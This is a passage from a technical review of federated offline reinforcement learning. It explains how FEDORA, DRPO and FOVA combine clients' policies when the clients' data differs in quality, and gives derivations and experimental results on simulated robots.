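| Averaged actors and critics | Both networks | Worse than training alone |

Pooling the logs is only a reference point here, because in a real federation each owner keeps its own logs. In ordinary supervised learning, pooling would be the ideal.

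Further tests with pooled data gave similar results. With 50 clients, half holding expert data and half holding data from a random policy, TD3-BC trained on the pool did worse than FEDORA, the paper's federated method, which gives more weight to clients whose policies seem better. Pooling also hurt CQL and IQL on Hopper, so the problem isn't limited to TD3-BC. FEDORA also beat pooled training on CityLearn, a simulation of energy storage in residential buildings, where ten clients had logs from policies trained to 75 or 25 per cent of the best performance. Pooling did better when 50 clients had expert and medium data. In those tests, across three robots, Rengarajan and colleagues describe FEDORA as equal to or better than pooled training.

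Pooled TD3-BC did worse than FEDORA, which shows that the data could be used better, but not that the poorer data did harm. Showing harm would also require pooling the five expert logs by themselves, and Rengarajan and colleagues describe no such run. They did test data rebalancing, which makes training favour highly rewarded transitions. On the ten-client data, rebalancing improved pooled TD3-BC, though not to FEDORA's level. The 50,000 transitions were the same, so plain TD3-BC had been making poor use of them.

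### Why averaging can be worse than training alone

FedAvg's size-based weights give each of the ten clients 10 per cent of the new model, so half of it comes from medium data. If the clients take only one gradient step per round, averaging amounts to training on the pool. With step size $\eta$, weights $w_i$ and client losses $L_i$,

$$\sum_i w_i\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla\Big(\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)\Big),$$

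and the weighted sum on the right is the loss on the pooled log. Averaging therefore inherits whatever goes wrong with pooling.

Rengarajan and colleagues got poor results from weighting clients by the average reward in their logs. The average was 3.6 per step in the expert logs and 3.11 in the medium ones, which gives similar weights of 10.7 and 9.3 per cent. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls. The medium policy earns a much lower return mainly because the robot falls sooner, and the average reward per step doesn't account for the length of a run.

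Local pessimism causes a different kind of loss. Suppose four clients with equally long logs face the obstacle from the earlier example. Three have logs with 24 right turns each and no left turns, and the fourth has a log with 99 left turns and no right turns. Before the penalty, all four critics estimate 58 for left and 43 for right. The penalty is again 60 divided by the square root of one plus the count.

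| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three clients | 58 − 60 = −2 | 43 − 12 = 31 |
| The fourth client | 58 − 6 = 52 | 43 − 60 = −17 |
| Average over the four | 11.5 | 19 |
| One critic on the pooled log | 58 − 6 = 52 | 43 − 7 = 36 |

The average wrongly favours turning right, because three clients penalise an action that they never tried but that the fourth client's data show to be good. Pooling the same logs gives the correct answer. This arithmetic is only an analogy for FedAvg, which averages parameters rather than values, but Rengarajan and colleagues identify the same danger in critics trained on local data.

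Qiao and colleagues measured how dividing data by quality affects performance. In one test, four clients held 12,000 Hopper transitions between them, half medium and half expert. Either two clients had all the expert data and two had all the medium data, or all four had data of the same quality. Across tests of this kind, existing methods did about 40 per cent worse when quality differed between clients. The methods were FEDORA, DRPO (proposed in *Federated Offline Policy Optimization with Dual Regularization*) and a federated version of CQL. The total data was the same in both arms and only its division between clients changed, so the presence of poor data cannot explain the drop.

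Long local training can also cause client drift. In Rengarajan and colleagues' larger simulations, 20 passes over 5,000 transitions came to roughly 380 gradient steps, all fitted to one client's log. By the end of a round, the clients' networks may have moved so far apart that their average represents a policy unlike any client's own. Qiao and colleagues found that the averaged policy was consistently worse than the clients' own policies were on average. This happened even when all four clients held medium-replay data, so drift does not require clients of different skill. Existing methods try to limit drift by penalizing local policies for departing from the shared one. In a test of DRPO, the penalty reduced the overall distance between local and shared policies, but only to around 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance rose slightly for one client.

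### Adding poor logs to good ones

Qiao and Yue started with two clients that each held 20,000 medium-expert transitions for the walker2d robot, then added low-quality data, which significantly lowered the score. They call this policy pollution, where a client with poor data learns a poor policy that then degrades the shared one. They give FEDORA as an example of an affected method, so estimating the quality of each client's policy does not fully prevent the problem. Qiao and colleagues obtained a similar result with DRPO. Two expert clients with 5,000 transitions each did better alone than when joined by two clients with medium or random data. These are the cleanest tests of the question because the good data stays the same. But Qiao and Yue worked on both papers, and each paper proposes a competing method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

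In principle, adding a log of poor driving can make a policy much safer. In the TD3-BC example, every logged robot turned left at the obstacle, and turning left scored only slightly higher than driving straight on, 2.9 to 2.75. If we add an equal number of records in which robots drove straight on and crashed, the critic learns that driving straight on has a true value of −100. With λ still at 0.05, the scores become 2.4 for turning left and −5.5 for driving straight on.

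The added data also weakened the actor's preference for a full left turn. A half turn, with steering at −0.5, appears in neither log. The actor would previously have preferred it only if the critic valued it above 63, but now a value above 53 is enough, so a smaller overestimate can make the robot hit the edge of the obstacle.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that sharing data between tasks produced both gains and losses when they used CQL on walker2d, a simulated robot. The robot had three tasks, each with its own log. The tasks differ only in their rewards, so a transition logged for one can be used for another with its reward recomputed.

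| Log for the task | Task | Transitions | Return with own log | Return with all three logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | Run forward | 109,900 | 998.9 | 966.2 |
| Medium-replay | Run backward | 109,980 | 1,298.6 | 1,147.5 |
| Medium-replay | Jump | 109,511 | 1,603.1 | 1,224.7 |
| Medium | Run forward | 27,646 | 297.4 | 848.7 |
| Medium | Run backward | 31,298 | 207.5 | 600.4 |
| Medium | Jump | 100,000 | 351.1 | 776.1 |
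| Medium-replay | Run forward | 109,900 | 590.1 | 701.4 |
| Medium | Run backward | 31,298 | 614.7 | 756.7 |
| Expert | Jump | 5,000 | 1,575.2 | 885.1 |

Each block of three rows is one experiment. Sharing helped in five of the nine cases, and it more than doubled the returns when all the data was medium-quality. The worst loss was in the last row, where the jumping task had 5,000 expert transitions and was given 28 times as much data from weaker policies doing other tasks. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because two of the experiments use logs of the same type and size for running forward and backward, yet the returns on these tasks without sharing differ between the two experiments by as much as a factor of three.

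Yu and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on how much worse than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ a learned policy $\pi$ can be:

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi_\beta)\;-\;c\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{D(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s)}{n(s)}}\right]\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,D(\pi,\pi_\beta).$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of records for state $s$, $D$ measures how far the policy departs from the logged behaviour, α is the strength of the penalty for departing from it, and $c$ grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The last term appears because the method departs from the logged behaviour only when the estimated gain exceeds the penalty. Extra data raises $n(s)$, which shrinks the middle term. If the extra data comes from a worse policy, it also lowers $J(\pi_\beta)$ and tends to raise $D$, since a good policy now differs more from the logged behaviour.

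For the expert jumping data, the divergence between the policy learned from the task's own log and the behaviour in the shared log rose from 3.12 to 27.5. But it also rose in every case where sharing helped, so a larger divergence doesn't by itself predict harm. Rengarajan and colleagues cite this work as proof that pooling data from policies of different skill can worsen distribution shift and lead to poor performance. The work shows that this can happen, but its extra data came from other tasks, and sharing helped more often than it hurt.

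The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose, conservative data sharing, admits a foreign transition only if its pessimistic value is high by the standards of the task's own log:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a)\;\ge\;P_k\big\{\hat{Q}(s',a')\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}_i\big\},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the pessimistic critic for task $i$, $\mathcal D_i$ is that task's own log and $P_k$ is a chosen percentile. On the jumping task this brought the divergence down to 2.91. Over all the test domains the method beat the next-best one by 17.5 per cent on average. In a set of simulated door and drawer tasks that give a reward only on success, training without sharing failed on most tasks, and even unselective sharing was an improvement. A federated client can't apply the rule as it stands, because it never sees the other clients' transitions.

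### What large mixed datasets show

Qiao and Yue treat CQL trained on the pooled logs as an upper bound for federated methods, which assumes that pooling does no harm. *D4RL* (Fu, 2020) offers a way to check this, because it includes data from mixtures of policies, chosen because real logs often contain them. Standard methods score well on these mixtures. The D4RL datasets are also far larger than a client's log. *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies* (2022) reports that each medium dataset has one million data points, and the medium-expert mixtures are about twice as large.

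The next table uses scores compiled in *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Park and Lee, 2025). The paper's own method first trains part of the critic to predict the next state, then runs an existing offline method as usual.

| Method | Robot | Medium data | Medium-expert mixture | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | Hopper | 67.0 | 102.2 | 113.0 |
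| TD3-BC | HalfCheetah | 43.5 | 76.8 | 94.0 |
| TD3-BC | Walker2d | 82.1 | 109.5 | 109.9 |
| TD3-BC with pretraining | Hopper | 71.5 | 113.0 | 113.4 |
| TD3-BC with pretraining | HalfCheetah | 49.2 | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| TD3-BC with pretraining | Walker2d | 87.1 | 111.6 | 111.0 |

Mixing medium and expert data helps a great deal if the alternative is medium data alone, but not if a million expert transitions are already available. In that case, plain TD3-BC loses 17 points on HalfCheetah and 11 on Hopper when trained on the mixture. IQL shows the same ordering on all three robots. With pretraining, the loss shrinks to two points or less, and the mixture does slightly better on Walker2d. ReBRAC even beats the online expert when trained on the HalfCheetah mixture. At this data size, the harm from medium data depends largely on the learning method, and the better methods nearly remove it.

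TD3-BC is an especially poor choice of baseline for small logs. In *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob, Islam and Precup (2021) trained TD3-BC, BCQ and behaviour cloning on one million, 100,000 and 5,000 expert transitions. In almost every test, TD3-BC was the best of the three with a million transitions and the worst with 5,000, the amount each of the ten Hopper clients had. Its actor matched the logged actions closely but did badly on expert transitions held back from training, which is the usual sign of overfitting. All the data was expert data, so mixed quality played no part. IQL declined similarly, for reasons Arnob and colleagues could not identify. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that Cal-QL, a relative of CQL, also depends strongly on dataset size.

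The ten-client pool was still small, about a fortieth the size of a D4RL mixture. Pooled training ran for 500,000 updates with batches of 256, or 2,560 passes over the pool's 50,000 transitions, so it could easily have overfit. The result also depends on when training stops. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), TD3-BC's total score on the D4RL walking robots was 737.8 at its best but 597.7 at the last step.

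Small logs and a fragile baseline are therefore enough to explain why the ten clients did badly alone, and they probably partly explain the disappointing result from pooling. They don't explain the 40 per cent drop that Qiao and colleagues found, because both sides of that comparison used the same methods and the same amount of data. The drop might still shrink if every client had a million transitions, but few clients with that much data would need to join a federation.

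## How does FEDORA combine the policies of many clients?

FEDORA (Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm) is a method for clients with small logs of unknown quality. Rengarajan and colleagues built it from FedAvg and TD3-BC, changing how the server weights the clients and how each client trains. The ensemble is the set of policies and critics that the clients send in, which the method uses together.

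1. The server sends its actor and critic, known as the federated policy and the federated critic, to a random selection of clients.
2. Each client starts from these two networks and trains them on its own log, alternating one gradient step for the critic with one for the actor.
3. The client estimates the value of its new policy. If the federated policy seems at least as good, the client will rely a little less on its own log in later rounds.
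4. The server averages the clients' actors and, separately, their critics, with more weight for clients that have higher estimates.

Sending both networks roughly doubles the traffic compared with sharing actors alone.

### Deriving the weights

Suppose the server had a score $U_i$ for how well the shared policy does on client $i$'s log. Choosing weights to maximise $\sum_i w_iU_i$ would give everything to the client with the highest score, and the shared policy would lose whatever the others had learned. Rengarajan and colleagues therefore add the entropy of the weights, a quantity that is largest when all weights are equal:

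$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_iU_i-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\log w_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i=1.$$

A small β favours equal weights and a large one favours high scores. To solve the problem, subtract $\nu(\sum_i w_i-1)$, where ν is a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the constraint, and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero:

$$U_i-\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log w_i+1\big)-\nu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_i=e^{\beta U_i}\,e^{-1-\beta\nu}.$$

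The last factor is the same for every client, so the condition that the weights sum to one determines it:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\beta U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta U_k}}.$$

This is the softmax function. Entropy is concave, so the solution is a maximum. With two clients that score 60 and 50 and β = 0.1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the objective is 63.1. The objective would be 60 with all the weight on the first client and 61.9 with equal weights.

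The server can't use this formula directly, because the shared policy that $U_i$ is supposed to score does not exist until the server has done the averaging. FEDORA substitutes the client's own estimate of the value of its own new policy:

$$J_i=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\big[Q_i(s,\pi_i(s))\big].$$

The client applies its actor to the states in its log and averages the critic's estimates for the actions that come out. These estimates are more accurate when the log is long, so the practical weight also includes the size of the dataset:

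$$w_i=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_i|\,e^{\beta J_i}}{\sum_k|\mathcal{D}_k|\,e^{\beta J_k}}.$$

The same derivation gives this version if the entropy term measures distance from FedAvg's weights instead of from equal weights, with $\log(w_i/q_i)$ replacing $\log w_i$, where $q_i=|\mathcal{D}_i|/|\mathcal{D}|$. At β = 0, the formula is the same as FedAvg's.

Rengarajan and colleagues used β = 0.1, so doubling a client's log has the same effect as raising its estimate by 6.9, because $e^{0.69}$ is about 2. Log size therefore matters little when estimates run into the hundreds. In a Hopper test with ten clients, they varied log size from 4,000 to 8,000 transitions within both the expert and medium groups, and FEDORA still performed well. The test would have been harder if the medium clients had had far longer logs than the experts.

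### Ten expert and ten medium clients

The Hopper logs make it possible to estimate what the formula does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward that never stops is worth 100 times its size, so the average rewards of 3.6 and 3.11 per step in the expert and medium logs suggest values of $J$ near 360 and 311. The gap of 49 gives each expert client $e^{4.9}$, or about 134, times the weight of a medium client:

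$$w_{\text{expert}}=\frac{134}{10\times134+10}\approx0.1,\qquad w_{\text{medium}}=\frac{1}{10\times134+10}\approx0.0007.$$

Together, the ten medium clients make up 0.7 per cent of the new model. FedAvg would have given them half.

These weights are an illustration, and real ones may differ because Hopper runs end when the robot falls, the learned policies differ from the ones that produced the logs, and the critics make errors. But Rengarajan and colleagues measured similar weights. Their experiments used 25 expert and 25 medium clients, with 20 clients taking part in each round. On all three robots tested, the average weight of the participating experts rose to 0.1 and that of the medium clients fell to 0.

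The figure of 0.1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weights sum to one. Once the medium clients have no weight, about ten experts must average about 0.1, whether they share the weight evenly or one of them has it all. The measurement does show that the critics' estimates separated the experts from the medium clients, and that this took time, as the formula would predict. Early in training the estimates are small, and a gap of 1 changes the weights by only about ten per cent, so medium clients still influence the first rounds.

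The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β. The last column shows how much more weight a client gets than another whose log is equally long but whose estimate is 10 lower.

| β | Weight of each expert | Weight of each medium client | Effect of a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | equal weights |
| 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.038 | 1.1 times |
| 0.05 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 1.6 times |
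| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.0007 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 0.100 | practically 0 | 22,000 times |

At β = 1, if the values of two experts differed by 10, which is less than three per cent, the average would consist almost entirely of one client's networks.

The right β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make β = 0.1 behave as β = 1 does in the table. Fujimoto and Gu avoided this problem in TD3-BC by dividing by the average size of the Q-values, but FEDORA's published weights include no such division.

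### The weighted critic and its optimistic target

The server averages the critics with the same weights as the actors:

$$Q_{\text{fed}}=\sum_i w_iQ_i.$$

As with the actors, it is the network parameters that the server averages. During the next round, each client uses the result in its Bellman target:

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,\max\big(Q_i(s',a'),\;Q_{\text{fed}}(s',a')\big),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the client's current actor takes in the next state. Rengarajan and colleagues call this federated optimism. It is meant to counter the local pessimism described earlier. At the start of a round the two critics are identical, so the maximum makes no difference until local training has moved them apart.

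In the earlier example, a client that had logged only right turns at the obstacle valued a left turn at −2. Suppose the federated critic still values it at 52. In the state one step earlier, driving forward earns −1. If the actor would turn left at the obstacle, the local critic gives a target of −1 + 0.99 × (−2), or about −3. The optimistic target uses the federated critic's value and is −1 + 0.99 × 52, or about 50.5, so the client learns something about left turns without seeing the log that contains them.

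The maximum also preserves overestimates. Suppose the federated critic wrongly estimates the value of driving straight on at 75, while a crash in this client's log lowers the client's own estimate to −100. If the actor would drive straight on, the target one step earlier is still −1 + 0.99 × 75 = 73.25. Within the round, local data cannot lower the target below the value implied by the federated critic.

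The crash can still lower the values in the next federated critic, but only in proportion to the client's weight. Clients with many crashes tend to have low estimates and therefore almost no weight, so FEDORA may discard the records from which the shared critic could learn what to avoid. The formula gives a client's actor and critic the same weight, so a client with a poor policy has little influence on the shared critic even if its log is useful, as crash records were in the earlier example where they made TD3-BC safer.

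This optimism is very different from usual practice in offline reinforcement learning. The standard TD3-BC target, as *SelfBC* (2024) describes it, takes the lower of two critics' estimates. Qiao and Yue also take a minimum on the server, across all the critics that clients upload. FEDORA relies on the actor's training to limit the effect of its critic's errors.

### Two pulls on the actor

Each client trains its actor to minimise

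$$d_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-Q_i(s,\pi(s))+(\pi(s)-a)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[(\pi(s)-\pi_{\text{fed}}(s))^2\Big].$$

The first bracket is the TD3-BC objective with its sign reversed and λ set to 1. The last term, the proximal term, penalises actions that differ from the federated policy's and is meant to limit client drift. The factor $d_i$ starts at 1 and can only decrease.

*Federated Offline Policy Optimization with Dual Regularization*, which proposes DRPO, criticises FEDORA for neglecting the double mismatch between a client's log, its policy and the other clients. This criticism is only partly fair, because FEDORA pulls the actor towards both the log and the federated policy. DRPO adds a separate adjustable strength for each pull.

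Together, the two squared terms favour an action between the logged one and the federated policy's. Suppose the log shows a right turn, with steering at +1, and the federated policy turns left, at −1. Without the Q-term, the best steering when $d_i$ is 1 is 0, which drives straight into the obstacle. The critic has to prevent this. A smaller $d_i$ also helps, because the best steering without the Q-term is $(d_i-1)/(d_i+1)$, which is −0.33 when $d_i$ is 0.5 and −0.82 when $d_i$ is 0.1.

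To decide whether to reduce $d_i$, the client compares its own estimate $J_i$ with an estimate for the federated policy it received:

$$J_i^{\text{fed}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\big[Q_{\text{fed}}(s,\pi_{\text{fed}}(s))\big].$$

If $J_i^{\text{fed}}\ge J_i$, local training doesn't seem to have improved the policy, so the client multiplies $d_i$ by 0.995. It takes 138 reductions to halve the influence of the local data. Since $d_i$ multiplies both the Q-term and the imitation term, a client with a very small $d_i$ mostly copies the federated policy on the states in its log.

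Rengarajan and colleagues found that $d_i$ fell during training for both expert and medium clients. They conclude that the federated policy increasingly outperformed the locally updated ones. But the comparison uses a different critic for each policy, so it cannot distinguish a better policy from a critic that assigns higher values. If training on a client's log corrects an inflated value, $J_i$ falls below $J_i^{\text{fed}}$, and the client then reduces the influence of that log.

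### The main experiments

The main tests used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 50 clients that each held 5,000 D4RL transitions. Half of the clients had expert data and the other half had medium data. In each of 1,000 rounds, 20 randomly chosen clients made 20 passes over their data. Rengarajan and colleagues ran every experiment with four random seeds.

FEDORA beat four other federated methods, all based on TD3-BC, on every robot. One simply averaged the clients' actors, and another averaged both the actors and the critics. A third added a proximal term to the averaging of both. The fourth, adapted from HDAFL, divided the actor into a part that all clients share and a part that each client keeps. All four levelled off at lower returns than FEDORA even after many rounds, so adding a proximal term was evidently not enough for plain averaging to match FEDORA.

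Further tests on Hopper varied one condition at a time.

| What varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the log per round | 1 to 40 | More passes gave faster learning |
| Share of clients taking part in each round | 10 to 50 per cent | Only minor effects |
| Share of expert clients | 20 to 50 per cent | Good performance even at 20 per cent |

With more than five local passes, FEDORA learned the task within the 1,000 rounds. This is surprising because more local training usually increases client drift.

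The weight formula helps explain why so few experts were enough. In a round with four experts and sixteen medium clients, and the same illustrative values of 360 and 311, the medium clients would together receive about 3 per cent of the weight, compared with 80 per cent under FedAvg.

However, the softmax ranks only the clients taking part in a round. With five clients per round and half of all clients holding expert data, about one round in 40 would include no expert clients, and medium clients would determine the entire update. FEDORA's steady results at ten per cent participation suggest that it recovers from such rounds. In another Hopper test, about a quarter of the 50 clients held each of four types of data (expert, medium, random and medium-replay), and FEDORA still did well with only a fifth of the clients taking part in each round.

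CityLearn was a test with more state variables and more randomness. The policy controls tanks of chilled water and hot water to even out a district's energy demand. FEDORA again beat pooled training and, after 150 rounds, the other federated methods.

After the 100 rounds of TurtleBot training, Rengarajan and colleagues ran the policies on the real robot. Only FEDORA's policy reached the target without hitting the obstacle. This setting is harder for FedAvg than the half-expert Hopper mixture, because only one of the four behaviour policies could reliably drive to the goal without a collision. The paper shows the paths that the robot drove, so the test demonstrates that FEDORA can work on hardware but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. The decay of local data can have contributed to the result only to a limited extent, because $d_i$ would still have been 0.61 even if a client had reduced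 it in every round.

### What each component contributes

Rengarajan and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that add or remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, on the ten-client Hopper setup described earlier. The first started with averaged actors, then averaged the critics as well, and then added FEDORA's components one by one. The weighted actor and the optimistic critic improved performance significantly. The second started with the full method and removed one component at a time.

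| Component removed | Effect on the shared policy |
|---|---|
| Weighted averaging of actors | Largest drop |
| Optimistic critic | Second-largest drop |
| Proximal term | Lower return, larger spread between seeds |
| Decay of local data | Lower return, larger spread between seeds |

On Walker2d, in a separate test, the decay made a significant difference.

The weighting is therefore the best-supported part of FEDORA. The case for the optimistic target is less clear, because Rengarajan and colleagues treat the weighted critic and the maximum as one component. A weighted critic with an ordinary target might have produced most of the gain. Taking a maximum is unusual in offline reinforcement learning, so the two are well worth testing separately.

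Another experiment replaced FEDORA's weights but kept the rest of the method. Weights based on each client's average reward had worked poorly. Rescaling the averages, by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest, improved the results, but they were still worse than with FEDORA's weights.

If the clients' averages are close to 3.6 and 3.11, the rescaled version gives medium clients almost no weight, as FEDORA eventually does. In that case, excluding poor clients can't fully explain FEDORA's advantage. Rengarajan and colleagues attribute it to judging each client by its learned policy rather than its logged reward. Timing may also matter, because the reward-based weights are fixed from the first round, whereas FEDORA's start nearly equal and give medium clients some early influence.

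### An independent rerun

Qiao and colleagues ran FEDORA's released code on four robots, the three above and a four-legged one called Ant. They compared it with FedAvg applied to TD3-BC and to CQL, using five seeds. All clients held the same type of data. The table gives the average return over the four robots.

| Data | FedAvg with TD3-BC | FedAvg with CQL | FEDORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 160 | 1,777 | 778 |
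| Medium | 231 | 2,666 | 1,939 |
| Medium-expert | 352 | 1,483 | 2,822 |
| Expert | 386 | 3,292 | 3,393 |
| All | 282 | 2,304 | 2,233 |

FEDORA scored about eight times as high as plain averaging with the same local learner, TD3-BC, which supports the finding that its additions matter. But plain averaging with CQL did about as well as FEDORA overall, and each won eight of the sixteen comparisons. The original experiments couldn't have shown this, because every federated baseline used TD3-BC. FEDORA did worst relative to averaging with CQL on the medium and medium-replay data. That fits TD3-BC's tendency to stay close to the logged behaviour, which hurts performance most when that behaviour is mediocre.

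The comparison isn't entirely fair to FEDORA, because its weights make little difference when all clients hold similar data. The averages also depend heavily on HalfCheetah, where returns are much larger than on Hopper. Qiao and colleagues were promoting their own method, but it isn't one of the two compared here. On six maze tasks, FEDORA averaged 45.6, CQL 26.0 and TD3-BC 17.1.

The rerun also measured running time. FEDORA was the slowest method tested on a set of robotic-hand tasks, at 14.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 5.5 for averaged TD3-BC and 7.6 for averaged CQL.

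### When a client's estimate is misleading

FEDORA weights clients by comparing their values of $J$, which makes sense only if the clients face the same environment and rewards. A robot takes longer to reach its target on thick carpet, so even the best possible policy for a carpeted home has a lower value than the best one for a tiled home. FEDORA would give the carpeted home a low weight, as if its policy were poor, and build the shared policy mostly from the tiled homes.

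Even in one environment, the comparison can be unfair because each client averages over the states in its own log. The TurtleBot's reward for reaching the target is worth about 37 from a hundred steps away and about 90 from ten. If two clients had equally good policies, but one recorded its log about ten steps from the target and the other about a hundred, their estimates would differ by about 54, ignoring the smaller rewards along the way. The client near the target would then get more than 200 times the weight. Evaluating every policy on the same set of states would remove this distortion, but FEDORA's server has no data of its own.

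The estimate also comes from the client's own critic, which was trained without any data from running the policy. An overestimate of 23 multiplies a client's weight by ten, and such errors are most likely where the client has little logged data. All participating clients start the round from the same federated critic, which gives some protection. Errors that raise every estimate equally cancel in the softmax, leaving only the differences that arise during local training. This protection may often be enough for honest clients, but a dishonest client could report a high value.

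The derivation finds the best weights for known scores of one shared policy. It doesn't cover averaging the parameters of several networks, which is what the server does, and the averaged network may perform worse than all of them. The proximal term keeps the clients' actions similar on the states in their own logs, but this doesn't guarantee similar parameters. Rengarajan and colleagues prove no theorem about the averaged policy. Qiao and colleagues included FEDORA in the tests where they found that averaged policies did worse than the clients' own.

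Choosing β is also hard in practice. Rengarajan and colleagues tried eight values between 0 and 5 on Hopper and measured the resulting policies in the simulator, which a federation limited to its logs cannot do. They found FEDORA robust to the choice of decay factor, but they tested this only on Hopper too. Each run on the simulated robots took about seven hours on a single machine, which may be why they used only four seeds. Four seeds are enough to establish the large gap between FEDORA and plain averaging, but they leave the order of the smaller components uncertain.

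## How do later methods handle clients with data of mixed quality?

FEDORA averages the clients' networks and gives more weight to clients whose own critics assign high values to their policies. Three later methods, DRPO, FOVA and FORLER, do not weight clients by quality. DRPO limits how far local training can move each client's policy, FOVA changes which actions each critic learns from, and FORLER replaces averaging with further training on the server.

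### DRPO: two adjustable pulls

DRPO (doubly regularized federated offline policy optimization) appeared in 2024. In each round, client $i$ looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_i,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_i(s,a)\big]-\lambda_1D(\pi,\pi_i^b)-\lambda_2D(\pi,\bar\pi),$$

where $\pi_i^b$ is the client's behaviour policy, $\bar\pi$ is the shared policy it has just received, and $D$ measures how far two policies differ. The first pull keeps the policy near actions for which the client has evidence. The second draws it towards actions that other clients have found useful, even if this client's log lacks them. The critic uses the CQL penalty. Each client then sends only its actor, and the server takes a plain average.

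In the earlier steering example, the log is at +1 and the shared policy is at −1. If $D$ is the squared distance, the best steering without the Q-term is $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$. The main settings in *Federated Offline Policy Optimization with Dual Regularization*, $\lambda_1=0.1$ and $\lambda_2=0.2$, give −0.33. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 5 gives −0.96, almost a full left turn.

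The main tests used three random seeds and ten clients, each of which had 5,000 D4RL transitions and trained for 1,000 local steps per round. The next table gives the average return across HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant.

| Data | Averaged behaviour cloning | CQL, each client alone | Averaged CQL | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 858 | 742 | 1,586 | 2,105 |
| Medium | 1,162 | 1,708 | 2,600 | 3,339 |
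| Expert | 2,239 | 2,397 | 3,281 | 4,303 |

DRPO beat averaged CQL on all twelve tasks, by 23 to 59 per cent, and often converged within 20 rounds. Averaged CQL also beat training alone on all twelve, which counts against the DRPO paper's argument that such simple combinations can do worse than training alone. Rengarajan and colleagues did see that failure, but they used TD3-BC, so it may depend on the local learning algorithm.

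In each of these tasks, all clients held the same type of data. The paper tested mixed quality only once, with four expert clients and one medium client, and it did so to compare settings of the two pulls, not to compare DRPO with other methods. The best result came with $\lambda_1=0.1$ and $\lambda_2=5$, which made the pull towards the shared policy 25 times as strong as in the main tests. The objective doesn't measure the quality of a client's log or of the shared policy, so somebody has to find the right balance by trial.

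### FOVA: choosing among three actions

Qiao and colleagues designed FOVA for clients whose data differs in quality. Its central idea is a "vote", although no client votes on anything. In each state, client $k$ considers an action from its own current policy, one from its behaviour policy and one from the shared policy, and picks the one that its own critic values most:

$$a^v(s)=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_{\text{local}},\,a_{\text{logged}},\,a_{\text{shared}}\}}Q_k(s,a).$$

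The critic then minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_k(s',a^v(s'))\big)^2\Big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\big[Q(s,a^v(s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The first part of the loss is the Bellman error, computed with the chosen action in the next state. This lets a client with poor data learn from the shared policy's better actions, and a client with good data ignore a poor shared policy. Because taking the highest of several estimates can also lead to overestimation, the second part is a CQL penalty on the chosen action. The penalty is the average estimated value of the chosen actions minus that of the logged actions, so it is close to zero when the logged action is the one chosen.

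FOVA also changes how the actor learns. In DRPO, each client improves its own policy, and no client directly optimises the average that the server will make. Qiao and colleagues start from the average instead. They ask which shared policy would have the highest estimated advantage on a client's log without straying far from it, and the answer is the behaviour policy with each action reweighted by its advantage. Each client trains its actor towards that answer by maximising

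$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[e^{(Q_k(s,a)-V_k(s))/\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_k(s,a)\big],$$

where $V_k(s)$ is the value of the chosen action. This is advantage-weighted regression, as in IQL, plus a term that rewards high Q-values. Here a small β makes the weights more selective. With the default of 5, a logged left turn worth 58 counts 20 times as much as a right turn worth 43. (In the exponent, the paper prints the value of the shared policy's action instead of $Q_k(s,a)$. Taken literally, that would give every logged action in a state the same weight, so the formula above uses the standard form.)

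The server takes plain averages of the clients' actors and critics. The clients and server share an objective only approximately, because each client computes the ideal shared policy from its own log and critic. Still, in a test on Hopper with medium-replay data, the averaged policy outperformed the clients' own policies throughout training, whereas with earlier methods it had fallen behind them.

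FOVA's main comparison is the FEDORA rerun described earlier, which also included DRPO. The figures are average returns for the walking robots and average scores for the mazes.

| Data | FEDORA | DRPO | FOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 778 | 2,297 | 2,558 |
| Medium | 1,939 | 3,510 | 3,585 |
| Medium-expert | 2,822 | 3,077 | 3,733 |
| Expert | 3,393 | 3,973 | 5,514 |
| All walking tasks | 2,233 | 3,214 | 3,847 |
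| Mazes | 45.6 | 49.8 | 74.9 |

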